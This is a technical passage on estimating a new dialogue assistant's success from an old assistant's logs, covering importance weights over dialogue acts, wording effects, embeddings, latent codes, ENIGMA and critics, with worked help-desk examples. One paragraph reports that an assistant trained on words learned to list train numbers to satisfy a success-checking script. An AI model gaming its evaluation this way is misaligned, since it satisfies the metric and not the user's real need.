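$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[W r]=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_c p_0(c\mid x)\,\frac{p_1(c\mid x)}{p_0(c\mid x)}\,m_0(x,c)=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_c p_1(c\mid x)\,m_0(x,c)$$

The new assistant's true value has $m_1$ in place of $m_0$, so

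$$\text{Bias}=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_c p_1(c\mid x)\,\big[m_0(x,c)-m_1(x,c)\big]$$

In the example this is $0.6\times(0.7-0.6)=0.06$. Collecting more conversations doesn't reduce the bias, because the formula doesn't depend on the size of the log. It weights each act's wording effect by how often the *new* assistant uses that act. A 30-point wording effect in an act that makes up 2% of its replies shifts the estimate by only 0.6 points, so it makes sense to check the new assistant's most common acts first.

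Saito and Joachims write the same bias in terms of pairs of texts:

$$\text{Bias}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\Big[\sum_{a<b}\pi_0(a\mid x,c)\,\pi_0(b\mid x,c)\,\big(q(x,a)-q(x,b)\big)\big(w(x,b)-w(x,a)\big)\Big]$$

Here $q(x,a)$ is the expected outcome of text $a$, and the sum runs over all pairs of texts within the act. The old assistant used the blunt "Which version do you use?" for 75% of its questions, and the new one uses the polite "Could you tell me your version?" for 90%. Success rates of 73.8% after the blunt question and 58.5% after the polite one would produce the averages of 70% for the old assistant and 60% for the new one. The utterance weights were 0.4 for the blunt question and 10.8 for the polite one, so the formula gives $0.2\times0.75\times0.25\times0.154\times10.4=0.06$, as before.

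Saito and Joachims conclude from the first two factors that the bias is small when the category nearly determines the action. This is true if the category does so under both policies, but not if it does so only under the old one. If the old assistant had used the polite wording for just 1% of its questions, the product of those factors would be much smaller, but the weight of the polite wording would be 270 and the bias would rise to 8.2 points. If it had never used the polite wording, that weight would be undefined and only the formula with averages would apply. This is usually the case with a new language model, since most of its exact sentences are not in the log.

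### When a biased estimate is more accurate

Ignoring wording also removes variance. Saito and Joachims prove that, under no direct effect, the variance of a single session's contribution to the estimate falls by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[r^2\mid x,c]\;\operatorname{Var}(w\mid x,c)\,\big]$$

The reduction in variance is large when utterance weights vary a lot within an act and when outcomes are large or noisy. Coarse labels are most useful in small logs, because the bias they introduce remains as the log grows while the variance shrinks.

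The table compares three sets of labels for the help-desk log. The true success rate is 56%. The typical error is the root mean squared error, in percentage points.

| Labels | Average estimate | Typical error, 400 sessions | Typical error, 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt question, polite question, answer | 56% | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| Question, answer | 62% | 7.8 | 6.1 |
| One label for everything | 54% | 3.2 | 2.1 |

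With 400 sessions, the biased act-level estimate is more accurate than the unbiased one, but this advantage disappears at about 620 sessions. It lasts much longer when replies are long. If the assistants' texts also differed as in the earlier case, with 200 tokens and a typical difference of 20% per token, utterance weights would need roughly a million sessions to be as accurate as an act-level estimate that is off by 6 points.

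Using one label for everything does well here only by luck. It ignores both the extra questions, which help, and their worse wording, which hurts, and the two errors nearly cancel. Finer labels therefore don't always reduce bias.

Saito and Joachims tested this trade-off in simulations. They described each action by an *embedding*, here a list of features, and weighted by how often each policy would produce those features. A dialogue act is the simplest case, with a single feature. With 1,000 possible actions, the mean squared error of ordinary weighting was 9.1 times that of their method for 800 logged decisions and 4.9 times for 25,600. With 10,000 decisions, the ratio rose from 3.0 to 15.0 as they made the outcomes noisier. In the earlier comparison, the advantage grew with the number of actions because going from 10 to 5,000 actions raised the error of ordinary weighting more than 300-fold.

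In another test, up to 900 of the 1,000 actions were impossible under the old policy. Their method was unaffected when it used the true feature weights, but it got worse when it had to estimate them. The error of ordinary weighting fell as more actions became impossible, because the drop in variance outweighed the growing bias. But the features in this test fully determined the expected outcome, so the actions the old policy could take provided all the necessary information about those it couldn't. In dialogue, a new style of wording may have effects that no logged reply shares.

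They then deliberately broke the no-direct-effect assumption by hiding some features of each action from the estimator. Each action had 20 yes-or-no features that affected the outcome. The error was lowest with 4 of them hidden, or 8 if the estimator had the true weights. An incomplete description of an action can therefore give a lower error than a complete one. The result doesn't show how many features of a reply a dialogue team can safely ignore, because that depends on how much each feature matters to users.

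### Choosing how fine the labels should be

Computing the bias requires the success rate that the team wants to estimate, so the team can't directly choose the labels with the lowest total error. Saito and Joachims use SLOPE, a selection method that doesn't require computing the bias. It starts from the finest labels, which should have the least bias and the widest confidence interval, and moves to coarser ones as long as each new estimate is compatible with every finer one. Two estimates are compatible if they differ by at most the coarser one's margin of error plus 1.45 times the finer one's.

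The test used 100,000 recommendations from an online fashion shop with 240 possible actions. The shop had run two recommendation policies live, so one policy's log could be used to estimate the other's click rate, and the estimate could be compared with the real rate. Weighting by item features with SLOPE beat ordinary weighting in about 80% of 150 resampled logs. Without SLOPE, it did about as well as ordinary weighting.

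On the help-desk log, SLOPE would typically pick the act-level labels, which have the largest error of the three label sets. With 10,000 sessions, the 95% margins are about 3.5 points for the split questions, 1.9 for the two acts and 1.0 for the single label. The act-level estimate passes because it is 6 points from the split-question estimate and the limit is $1.9+1.45\times3.5=7.0$. The single label fails because it is 8 points from the act-level estimate and the limit is 3.8. SLOPE's stronger guarantee doesn't apply here because bias doesn't grow as the labels get coarser, but the more basic problem is that the limit is loose when the finest estimate is noisy. Saito and Joachims saw something similar when they used a refined version of SLOPE to tune other estimators, as it seemed to favour low variance even when this led to high bias.

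### Tests for a wording effect

Testing the change in the estimate directly is a more sensitive check, because both estimates come from the same sessions and share much of their random error. Splitting the questions by politeness lowers the estimate from 62% to 56%, and the standard error of this difference is 1.6 points. The change is almost four times its standard error, so this test would usually detect a problem that SLOPE does not flag. The team can get the standard error by resampling sessions and recomputing both estimates each time.

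The test covers only the split the team thought of. If users dislike the new questions because they are long, splitting by politeness may leave the estimate unchanged. Trying many splits until one changes the estimate is also risky, because some will by chance. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* recommends developing the categories on one part of the data, half by default, and using the rest only once, for the final estimate.

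Regression can test several features at once. Within one act, the team predicts the outcome from the context and from features such as length, tone and correctness, then multiplies each feature's coefficient by the difference between the two assistants' averages for that feature. Suppose every ten extra words in a question lower the success rate by 4 points, and the new assistant's questions average 35 words instead of 10. The predicted wording effect is a 10-point drop, which would account for the whole 6-point bias. But if the longest logged question has 20 words, the prediction depends on the trend continuing well beyond the data.

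Longer questions may also occur in harder cases. Comparing texts within the same context is fair if the log contains everything the old assistant read, but contexts rarely repeat, so the regression has to adjust for their difficulty. The regression may also attribute to length an effect of something that accompanies it, such as more specific instructions.

The obvious solution is to adjust for everything else in the text, typically by representing length, content and style with embeddings, as *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) describes. In *The Confounder Trap*, Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) show that this can fail because an embedding of the whole question also encodes whether it is polite, so there may be no blunt and polite questions that are otherwise comparable. They prove that if the best possible classifier predicts politeness from the embedding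 with an error rate of $R$, at most a share $R/\alpha$ of the texts have a predicted probability between $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. With an error rate of 1%, for example, at most 10% of the questions have a predicted probability of being polite between 10% and 90%.

Their remedy is to remove the words that define the feature before computing the embedding. This reduced the bias in their simulations. It suits features that depend on particular words. For politeness, the team would have to list all the cues, and for length or correctness such a list may not exist.

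If the team has already run an A/B test of model B against model A on live users, it can estimate B's success rate from A's log with act-level weights and compare the estimate with the measured rate. This catches errors in the labels and propensities as well as in the assumption about wording, although errors in opposite directions can cancel. With 10,000 sessions in A's log and 2,000 live sessions for B, the difference has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the comparison would probably detect a 6-point bias but could easily miss a 2-point one. Close agreement also supports the method only for the change from A to B. If B was a minor update and the new model comes from another developer, the new model's wording may differ far more from A's.

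The team can also compare the two assistants' wording directly, using the replies it already sampled from the new model to compute the weights. A judge model predicts the success of old and new questions in the same contexts. If it rates the new questions 8 points lower and the answers the same, the estimated bias is $0.6\times8=4.8$ points. The judge has to predict outcomes *within* each act, because one that only distinguishes questions from answers could look accurate on the whole log and still be useless here. A judge can also be wrong about unfamiliar text, as Landesberg and Narayan found when their calibrated judge overrated the deliberately unhelpful policy.

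### Styles that never occur in the log

Suppose the new assistant asks for the version, the operating system and the error code in one message, which the old one never did. Perhaps 70% of users who get this message solve their problem, or perhaps 40% do because the rest give up. The old assistant's log would be the same in both cases, so we can't use it to work out which is true.

None of these tests avoids this problem. Regression and finer labels rely on the outcomes of logged texts. An A/B test adds outcomes only for the styles the tested model used. The judge reads the new message but not the user's reaction to it.

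With finer labels, the team can at least detect that the style is missing from the old log. If three-part questions make up half of the new assistant's replies and have their own label, the average weight falls to about 0.5, whereas it is 1 with the broader label "asks". The team therefore needs to read the new assistant's replies before choosing labels, since labels based on the old log alone could hide the gap.

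### When wording is what changed

Act-level weights ignore wording, which is what a new language model changes. Suppose both assistants answer every question straight away, but the old one's answers are correct 60% of the time and the new one's 90%. Correct answers solve the problem in 75% of sessions and wrong ones in 12.5%, so the new model would raise the success rate from 50% to 69%. Because both assistants always choose the same act, every act-level weight is 1, and the team would estimate a success rate of 50% and conclude that the new model makes no difference.

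Ignoring wording is much safer if the outcome can't depend on it. This holds for the agents in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* if their environment receives only the executable action and not the text behind it. A human user, however, reads the text, and its wording may change what the user writes next.

One way to address the objection is to use richer labels. If the team labels answers as correct or incorrect, the weights become $0.9/0.6=1.5$ and $0.1/0.4=0.25$, and the estimate is 69%, which is correct. The ESS falls only to 73% of the log's size. The style labels in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* serve the same purpose. But more labels make the weights more variable, and the labeller has to judge correctness without seeing the user's reaction.

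Another reply is to keep the act-level weights and add an outcome model $\hat R(x,a)$ that reads the text:

$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_a\pi_1(a\mid x_i)\,\hat R(x_i,a)+W_i\big(r_i-\hat R(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

This is the doubly robust estimator with the act-level weight in place of the utterance weight. Writing $\hat m_0$ and $\hat m_1$ for the model's average predictions for the old and new wording of an act, the bias becomes

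$$\mathbb{E}_x\sum_c p_1(c\mid x)\Big[(m_0-m_1)-(\hat m_0-\hat m_1)\Big]$$

Only errors in the predicted *difference* between wordings bias the estimate. If the model's predictions for both wordings of the question are 10 points too low, the errors cancel and the estimate is still 56%. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Conjunct Effect Modeling* uses the term *local correctness* for the condition that the predicted difference is correct. If the model predicts only half of the true difference, the estimate is 59%, and if it predicts no difference, the estimate is back at 62%.

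The correction can also add bias. *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces* (Shimizu and Forastiere, 2023) states that a version of this estimator is unbiased if either the no-direct-effect assumption holds or the outcome model is right. But by the paper's bias formula, the assumption isn't enough if the model predicts nonexistent differences between wordings. For example, if both wordings of the question succeed 70% of the time but the model predicts a success rate 15.4 points lower for the polite one, the estimate falls from the correct 62% to 56%.

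In simulations, *Conjunct Effect Modeling* found that weighting by clusters of actions alone often produced a large bias, and that adding an outcome model greatly reduced the error. With 4,000 actions, the combination had 11% of the mean squared error of the standard doubly robust estimator. The best version was trained on pairs of different actions taken in the same context, which were available because the same 200 simulated users kept returning. Conversation logs almost never contain two replies to the same context, so a dialogue team would probably have to use the simpler version, which predicts the outcome of each reply directly. That version also did much better than clusters alone.

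If the team can't model the effect of wording from the log, it can report a range, as it could for unsupported replies. With no assumption about the new questions, the new assistant's success rate is anywhere from 20% to 80%. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, narrow such ranges by assuming that the expected outcome differs between two cases by at most a constant $L$ times the distance between them. They vary $L$ to show how the conclusion depends on it. They measure distance between contexts in which the policy takes the same action, so a dialogue team would have to define a distance between texts instead. Suppose the new questions are at a distance of 0.2 from the nearest logged ones, which succeed 70% of the time. With $L=0.5$, the new questions' success rate would be between 60% and 80%, and the new assistant's between 56% and 68%. The team can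 use the log to show that $L$ is too small for the styles it contains, but not that $L$ is large enough for a new style.

The team can also calculate how much less often the new assistant's replies would have to succeed, because of their wording, to cancel its estimated lead. The act-level estimate puts the new assistant 8 points ahead, and questions make up 60% of its replies. If its answers work as well as the old assistant's, its questions would have to succeed about 13 points less often to cancel the lead. If its answers are worse by the same amount as its questions, a drop of 8 points in both is enough.

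## Units between dialogue acts and full text

Exact texts almost never recur in a log, and dialogue acts leave out everything about a reply that the labels don't cover. Several research groups have tried to learn a unit between the two from data. Some let replies share weight when an embedding places them close together. Others build assistants that pick an internal code before writing, or train a network to output the weights.

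### Letting similar sentences share weight

*Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that write personalised text, such as film descriptions. For each user, a small policy picks a prompt, a language model with fixed parameters writes a sentence from it, and the user reacts, for example by clicking. Kiyohara and colleagues weight by the sentence rather than the prompt, the more obvious action unit, because users never see the prompt and two prompts can produce nearly the same sentence. They also count feedback on one sentence as evidence about similar ones.

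They measure similarity with a *kernel* $K_\tau(s,s')$, a function that is large when two sentences are close and small when they are far apart. The weight of a logged sentence $s$ in context $x$ is

$$w_\tau(x,s)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\pi_1(\cdot\mid x)}\,[K_\tau(s,s')]}{\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\,[K_\tau(s,s')]}$$

The numerator of the weight is the average similarity between the logged sentence and what the new policy would write in the same context, and the denominator is the same average for the old policy. A uniform kernel gives 1 to every sentence within a fixed distance of the logged one and 0 to the rest, so the weight is the new policy's probability of writing a sentence within that distance, divided by the old policy's. With a Gaussian kernel, similarity falls gradually with distance. The *bandwidth* $\tau$ sets how far apart two sentences can be and still count as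 similar.

A dialogue team could compute this weight without token probabilities by sampling replies from both assistants and embedding them, but it would still need to run the old model.

In the help-desk example, the old assistant asks the blunt question in 15% of its replies and the polite one in 5%. The new assistant asks the blunt question in 6% and the polite one in 54%. The true success rate is 56%. The table shows how the weights change as the bandwidth grows. In all rows but the last, questions and answers have a similarity of 0.

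| Similarity of the two questions | Weight, blunt | Weight, polite | Average weight | Self-normalised estimate | ESS of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 10.8 | 1 | 56% | 1,650 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 8.4 | 0.93 | 57% | 2,270 |
| 0.5 | 1.89 | 4.56 | 0.91 | 60% | 4,680 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 62% | 5,000 |
| 1, and answers count as similar too | 1 | 1 | 1 | 54% | 10,000 |

With a very narrow bandwidth, each text resembles only itself, so the weights match those at the utterance level. As the bandwidth widens, the weights first approach the act-level weights and then all become 1, as they would if every reply had the same label.

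In the second and third rows, the average weight is below 1 even though the old assistant could have written every reply. This happens because the formula smooths the old assistant's probabilities, but the logged replies still follow the unsmoothed ones. A team that uses the average weight to check support could wrongly conclude that support is missing. It can avoid this by drawing a random neighbour of each logged reply, with probabilities given by the kernel, and using the ratio at that neighbour. This brings the average weight back to 1, but it raises the estimate in the third row to 61%, because the extra draw blurs the two questions further.

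Kiyohara and colleagues prove that the main source of bias is the difference between the average outcomes of the old and new policies' sentences within a neighbourhood. This is the same wording effect that occurs within a dialogue act. A narrower bandwidth reduces the effect but leaves more variance. The support condition is weaker than for exact texts, since the old policy only needs some chance of writing something similar to what the new policy might write.

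Their experiments measure how well the method trains a prompt policy. In simulations with 1,000 prompts, it learned a better policy from 500 logged records than four other methods, including regression and ordinary importance weighting, learned from 8,000. In a second test, the language model Mistral-7B described films, with 1,000 candidate prompts and 50,000 logged records. Averaged over 25 runs, the learned policy improved on using no prompt by about five times as much as the other methods did.

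Both tests suit the method. In the simulations, the expected outcome was a linear function of the sentence's embedding, so a small change in the embedding could not cause a large change in the outcome. In the film test, the ratings came from a trained language model rather than real users, who might react strongly to a small difference in wording.

Estimating the denominator also requires care. When Kiyohara and colleagues used 100 sampled sentences, the results depended heavily on the bandwidth. The method was more robust when they trained a network to predict the average similarity. They explain that predicting 0.0001 where the truth is 0.00001 barely changes the squared error, so the network can overestimate tiny values and avoid huge weights. This helps in training, but in an evaluation the same error would make a weight ten times too small. Clipping also reduces large weights, but it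 has a known threshold, so the team can identify which weights it changed. With the network, they can't.

### Learning which replies are alike

A general-purpose embedding may separate replies by topic and tone when the outcome depends on something else. In *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Cief, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023) instead learn the embedding from the logged outcomes. They fit a model that predicts the outcome as the dot product of the context's features and a vector for the action. They discard the predictions and use the vectors as embeddings, so two actions count as similar if the model predicts that users respond to them similarly.

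Computing the weights requires a classifier trained to predict the action from its vector, which has some random noise added to it. The weight for each logged action is the average of the original importance ratios over all the actions that are possible according to the classifier. Actions with similar vectors therefore get similar weights.

In a small simulation with 1,000 logged decisions, the error of the outcome model's own predictions rose from 0.64 to 62.3 as the number of actions rose from 50 to 1,000. The error of weighting with vectors from the same model went from 0.56 to 0.55, while the error of ordinary weighting rose from 0.63 to 0.70. Cief and colleagues conclude that a model can predict outcomes badly and still learn which actions are similar.

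The simulation is weak evidence for that conclusion. With 1,000 actions and 1,000 records, each action appeared about once, so the model can't have learned much about any of them. The old policy's preferences were also random and unrelated to how well each action worked. Averaging the weights of even unrelated actions would then reduce the variance and add little bias.

A more convincing test used real data, 10,000 records from the fashion shop whose log Saito and Joachims had used. The learned vectors gave a more accurate estimate than ordinary weighting in about 75% of 150 resampled logs, compared with about 65% for the item features with SLOPE. In a further simulation, learning the vectors didn't help when the given features were few and complete, but it did when Cief and colleagues hid enough of them.

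None of these experiments involves text. The fashion shop's items recurred many times, whereas a vector for each logged reply would usually have to be learned from a single outcome. A dialogue team would therefore have to start from text embeddings and adjust them to predict outcomes. It should use separate sessions for this adjustment and for the estimate, since a flexible model could otherwise memorise which replies succeeded.

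Replies can also be grouped directly by their outcomes. According to Cief and colleagues, *Offline Policy Evaluation in Large Action Spaces via Outcome-Oriented Action Grouping* (Peng et al., 2023) clusters similar actions and uses the clusters' propensities. The bias from pooling two texts depends on the difference in their expected outcomes. If a clarifying question and a direct answer both succeed 70% of the time in a given context, they can share a weight without any bias, even though they are different dialogue acts. However, forming perfect groups would require knowing the expected outcome of every reply the new assistant might give, and a team with that knowledge could evaluate the assistant without weights.

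Cief and colleagues point out that weighting in an embedding space is itself a way of predicting outcomes. The same is true of the kernel weights. For a single context, changing the order of the sums gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_\tau(s_i)\,r_i=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\pi_1}\big[\hat r(s')\big],\qquad \hat r(s')=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{K_\tau(s_i,s')}{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_0}[K_\tau(s_i,s)]}\,r_i$$

The estimate is the average predicted success of the new assistant's replies, each predicted from the outcomes of similar logged replies. If the new assistant gives step-by-step instructions and the most similar logged replies are one-line answers, the estimate assigns the instructions roughly the success rate of the one-line answers.

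### Assistants that choose a code before they write

Some assistants have a built-in unit between dialogue acts and text. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi, 2019) splits the assistant into two networks. An *encoder* reads the conversation and samples a code $z$, and a *decoder* turns the code into a sentence. In the paper's main experiments, a code consists of ten variables with 20 possible values each, which allows about ten trillion combinations. The two networks learn to use these values by imitating human conversations, without anyone defining what the values mean.

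Reinforcement learning then improves the encoder's choice of codes and leaves the decoder unchanged. Zhao and colleagues don't form importance ratios, but this design makes an exact ratio possible. If the log stores the code along with the text, the weight for an assistant with a retrained encoder $p_1$ is

$$\frac{p_1(z\mid x)\,g(a\mid z)}{p_0(z\mid x)\,g(a\mid z)}=\frac{p_1(z\mid x)}{p_0(z\mid x)}=\prod_{m=1}^{10}\frac{p_1(z_m\mid x)}{p_0(z_m\mid x)}$$

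where $g$ is the shared decoder. Its probabilities cancel, as they do for a controller and a frozen text generator, so the estimate is unbiased whatever the codes mean and however users react to wording. If each of the ten ratios is independent and has a variance of 0.04, about 68% of the log remains usable for one turn.

Weights based on the text alone would vary no more than this, and possibly less, because several codes can lead to the same sentence. But computing those weights would mean summing over all ten trillion codes, so it is much easier to store the code during the conversation than to compute weights without it later.

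The codes seem to carry enough information to steer a conversation. Zhao and colleagues tested them on MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about tasks such as finding a train. A script counted a conversation as a success if the assistant's replies contained all the requested information. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 57% to 79% with codes and from 61% to 79% with words. But BLEU, a measure of overlap with human replies, fell from 19.1 to 12.8 with codes and from 18.9 to 1.4 with words, because the assistant trained on words had learned to list train numbers to satisfy the script. The user's side of each conversation stayed as recorded, so the test doesn't show how people would have responded.

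Zhao and colleagues found that without a penalty for concentrating on a few codes, the encoder explored too little during reinforcement learning, and its best reward in a negotiation task was 4.23, compared with 7.27 with the penalty. Its log, like that of a nearly deterministic controller, would contain little support for other choices.

In *LAVA*, Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues (2020) suspect that such codes describe the preceding conversation more than the reply, because the encoder learns them from the context alone. So they train a separate network to compress human replies into codes and reconstruct the replies from those codes. Replies that do similar things should then have similar codes. In one version, they freeze this network's decoder and train only a new encoder that maps conversations to codes. Two encoders trained this way share a decoder, so an importance ratio over their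 codes is exact as long as later training doesn't change the decoder.

A current language model usually has no code of this kind, since it produces tokens directly from the context. Another encoder and decoder trained from scratch wouldn't help, because code 7 might lead to a greeting in one model and a price in the other. The ratio of the two models' probabilities for code 7 would then have no useful meaning.

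A possible workaround is to use the network that compresses replies in *LAVA*, which can assign a code to any text, whoever wrote it. A team could code the replies of both assistants and compare how often each code occurs. The codes would then be learned dialogue acts, and the estimate would again leave out any effect of wording differences between replies with the same code.

### Learning the weight from conversations

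*Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* introduces ENIGMA, which treats each utterance as an action and trains a network to output a weight for each stage of a logged conversation. The methods described so far all start from probabilities or from samples of both assistants' replies, but ENIGMA needs neither token probabilities nor the old assistant.

ENIGMA first pads every conversation with empty turns to a fixed maximum length and then starts a new one, because the technique for learning the weights assumes a process that never ends. Suppose 80% of conversations succeed after five turns and 20% fail after ten. Without padding, the average reward per turn would be $0.8/6=0.133$. If the failures also took five turns, it would be 0.16, although the success rate is the same. With padding to ten turns, it is 0.08 in both cases, and multiplying by ten gives the success rate.

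The second step is to learn the ratio $\zeta(s,a)$. It measures how much more often the new assistant would reach conversation state $s$ and give reply $a$ than the log shows. Every state at one turn must arise from a state and a reply at the turn before, or from the start of a new conversation. With the correct weights, moving one turn forward therefore leaves every average unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\Big[\zeta(s,a)\big(\nu(s',a')-\nu(s,a)\big)\Big]=0\quad\text{for every function }\nu$$

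Here $s'$ is the next state in the log and $a'$ is a fresh reply from the new assistant. One network is trained to find a function $\nu$ that violates the condition, and a second is trained to adjust $\zeta$ to remove the violation. Both build on RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text. A penalty on large values of $\zeta$ stabilises training.

Finally, ENIGMA uses the weight of each complete conversation to compute a self-normalised average of the outcomes. Without this step, the estimates did not approach the true scores in a test with two of the assistants.

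The second step also implicitly determines the action unit. For a single turn, the condition requires the weighted log to match the new assistant's replies on every feature that $\nu$ can detect. Suppose the $\nu$ network in the help-desk example could only distinguish questions from answers. Weights of 3 for all questions and 0.5 for all answers would satisfy the condition, and the penalty would favour this solution because it has the most even weights. If the network could also distinguish blunt questions from polite ones, their weights would have to be 0.4 and 10.8 respectively.

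### How well the learned weights predict human scores

The main test used 24 flight-booking assistants trained on AirDialogue, a set of about 402,000 conversations between people. Twenty volunteers held five conversations with each assistant, which gave 2,400 scored conversations. ENIGMA then estimated each assistant's score from conversations with the other 23. A second test used 29 chatbots trained on the ConvAI2 dataset. People had rated these chatbots on ten qualities, such as fluency. The table gives average correlations between estimated and human scores. In *self-play*, a simulated user or a copy of the assistant takes the human's place.

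| Test | ENIGMA | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| AirDialogue, all 24 assistants | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| AirDialogue, better assistants only | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| ConvAI2, full log | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| ConvAI2, random 10% of the log | 0.73 | not reported |
| ConvAI2, near-identical conversations removed | 0.65 | 0.36 |

For the last row, the researchers removed conversations in which the evaluated chatbot's reply would have been within 15 edits of the logged one at every turn. The full log contained many such conversations because some of the chatbots differed only slightly in how they sampled their text. The drop from 0.97 to 0.65 suggests that much of ENIGMA's success came from these near-exact matches.

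The researchers didn't repeat this test on AirDialogue because too little of the log would have remained. Most of those assistants had learned template replies, so nearly all conversations about cancelling a booking would have disappeared. The volunteers could also choose from ready-made messages, which probably made the conversations even more alike.

Estimates can correlate highly with true scores across assistants and still be inaccurate. If every estimate were half the true score, the correlation would be 1. A wide range of quality also makes a high correlation more likely, and some of the flight-booking assistants were very poor. A team with one old and one new assistant needs to know the error in the difference between their two scores, which the correlation doesn't give. On ConvAI2, the errors were largest for the best and worst chatbots. The researchers attribute this to a shortage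 of conversations with extreme ratings. The same shortage would be a problem for a team whose new model is much better than anything in its log.

All these assistants predate current language models. Each test used logs from more than 20 of them, but many teams have logs from only one or two. Learning the ratio doesn't remove the need for overlap either. *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* notes that the lowest possible error of any such method grows with the size of the true ratio, whether or not the method computes that ratio from propensities.

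### Predicting the outcome with a critic

A *critic* estimates the new assistant's success rate without importance weights. It is a network $Q(s,a)$ that predicts the eventual outcome from the conversation so far, $s$, and the assistant's next reply, $a$. At the last turn, the critic is trained to match the logged outcome. At earlier turns, it is trained to match its own prediction one turn later, with the new assistant's reply in place of the logged one. The estimate is the average prediction for the new assistant's first replies.

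The only outcome comes at the end of the dialogue, so information about it has to pass back through every earlier turn. In the test with two flight-booking assistants, a critic-based method's estimates stayed at 0, while ENIGMA's approached the true scores.

Lubis and co-authors had more success in *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), where they trained critics on a fixed collection of conversations. The action could be a sequence of words, a latent code or a semantic dialogue act, so they could compare systems with different designs. They report that the critic's scores correlated strongly with people's judgements in an interactive user trial. As with ENIGMA, this correlation supports using the method to rank systems but doesn't establish the error of a single estimate.

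With a critic, the choice of action unit becomes a choice of what the critic takes as input. A critic given only dialogue acts can't detect the effects of wording, while one given the full text has to learn from the log which differences in wording matter.

### How a learned judgement of likeness can fail

Except for the exact ratio over shared codes, these methods replace exact matching with a learned measure of similarity, which can be wrong even for texts that look nearly identical. Suppose the help-desk assistant tells users to back up their accounts either *before* an update, which is correct, or *after* it, which is not. An embedding might place these two instructions very close together. If the old assistant usually gives the correct instruction and the new assistant often doesn't, a kernel that treats the instructions as the same would miss the difference, just as act-level weights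 miss a change in how often answers are correct.

Learning the embedding from outcomes would help here, because the log contains the results of both instructions. If the old assistant had always given the correct instruction, the log would have no results for the wrong one, and the model would probably treat the wrong instruction as a harmless rewording. Conversely, if the old assistant used a formal tone mainly with business customers, who succeed more often anyway, the model may treat formal and informal replies as different actions even though the difference in success comes from the customers.

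The similarity of two replies can also depend on the context. "Restart the service" and a numbered list of steps may work equally well for a system administrator, but a beginner might need the list. A kernel that compares only the two texts would give them the same similarity in both conversations.

A team can test the judgement by hiding one kind of reply and predicting its success from the replies that the method treats as similar. In the help-desk log, it could remove the 500 sessions with the polite question and predict their success rate from the 1,500 with the blunt one. The prediction would be about 74%, but the actual rate is about 59%. Assuming the two questions occur in comparable contexts, the difference is about six times its standard error, so the team would know not to pool the two wordings. The test is most informative when the hidden replies differ from the rest of the log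 about as much as the new assistant's replies do.

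## Carrying the ratio across the turns of a session

A help-desk session usually has several turns, and often nobody knows until the last one whether the user's problem is solved. Let $s_t$ be everything the assistant has read by turn $t$ and $a_t$ its reply. Since the user's side of the conversation cancels, the weight of a session with $T$ turns is

$$w_{1:T}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}w_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{\pi_1(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

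The ratio for a session is a product of weights whichever action unit we choose. With tokens, the product runs over every token in the assistant's replies. With dialogue acts, each $w_t$ is an act-level weight.

### How fast the usable log shrinks

Suppose the old help-desk assistant asks a question with probability 0.2 at every turn and the new one with probability 0.6, regardless of what happened before. The average squared weight is 2 per turn, so the ESS is 50% after one turn and halves with each further turn. The table also shows the ESS for exact wordings, using the earlier example with a blunt and a polite question.

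| Turns | ESS of 10,000 sessions, acts | ESS, exact wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 1,650 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 273 |
| 4 | 625 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | below 1 |

Weighting by dialogue act slows the decline in effective sample size but doesn't stop it. The effective sample size is 6.25% of the log at four turns and 0.1% at ten. The length of session the log can support depends mostly on how much the two assistants differ. If the new one asked 30% of the time instead of 60%, the effective sample size at ten turns would be 55% of the log, and if it asked 25% of the time, 86%.

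Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, give dialogue systems as an example of a long-horizon problem, since a conversation can take dozens of responses. They prove that the mean squared error of an importance-weighted estimate can grow as fast as $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of decisions. With self-normalised weights, the number of sessions needed to shrink the error by a constant factor can also grow as $2^H$.

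One remedy is to make each decision cover more steps. An *option* is an action that runs for several steps under its own fixed rules. If both policies use the same rules within each option, only the choice of option enters the weight. With options of at least $J$ steps, the worst case falls from $2^H$ to $2^{H/J}$. In a simulated taxi task, the error with options was about a tenth of the error with single steps.

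A dialogue act written by a frozen text generator is an option in this sense, since one choice replaces a few hundred token choices. If both assistants use the same two-turn script to collect, say, the software version and the error code, choosing the script would also be one decision. Ten turns made up of five such scripts would leave 3% of the log instead of 0.1%, assuming the same probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 for each choice.

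The team might also drop some ratios from the product. Let $A$ be the product of the ratios it keeps and $B$ the product of those it drops. Since $B$ averages 1 under the old policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[A\,B\,r]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[A\,r]+\operatorname{Cov}(A\,r,\,B)$$

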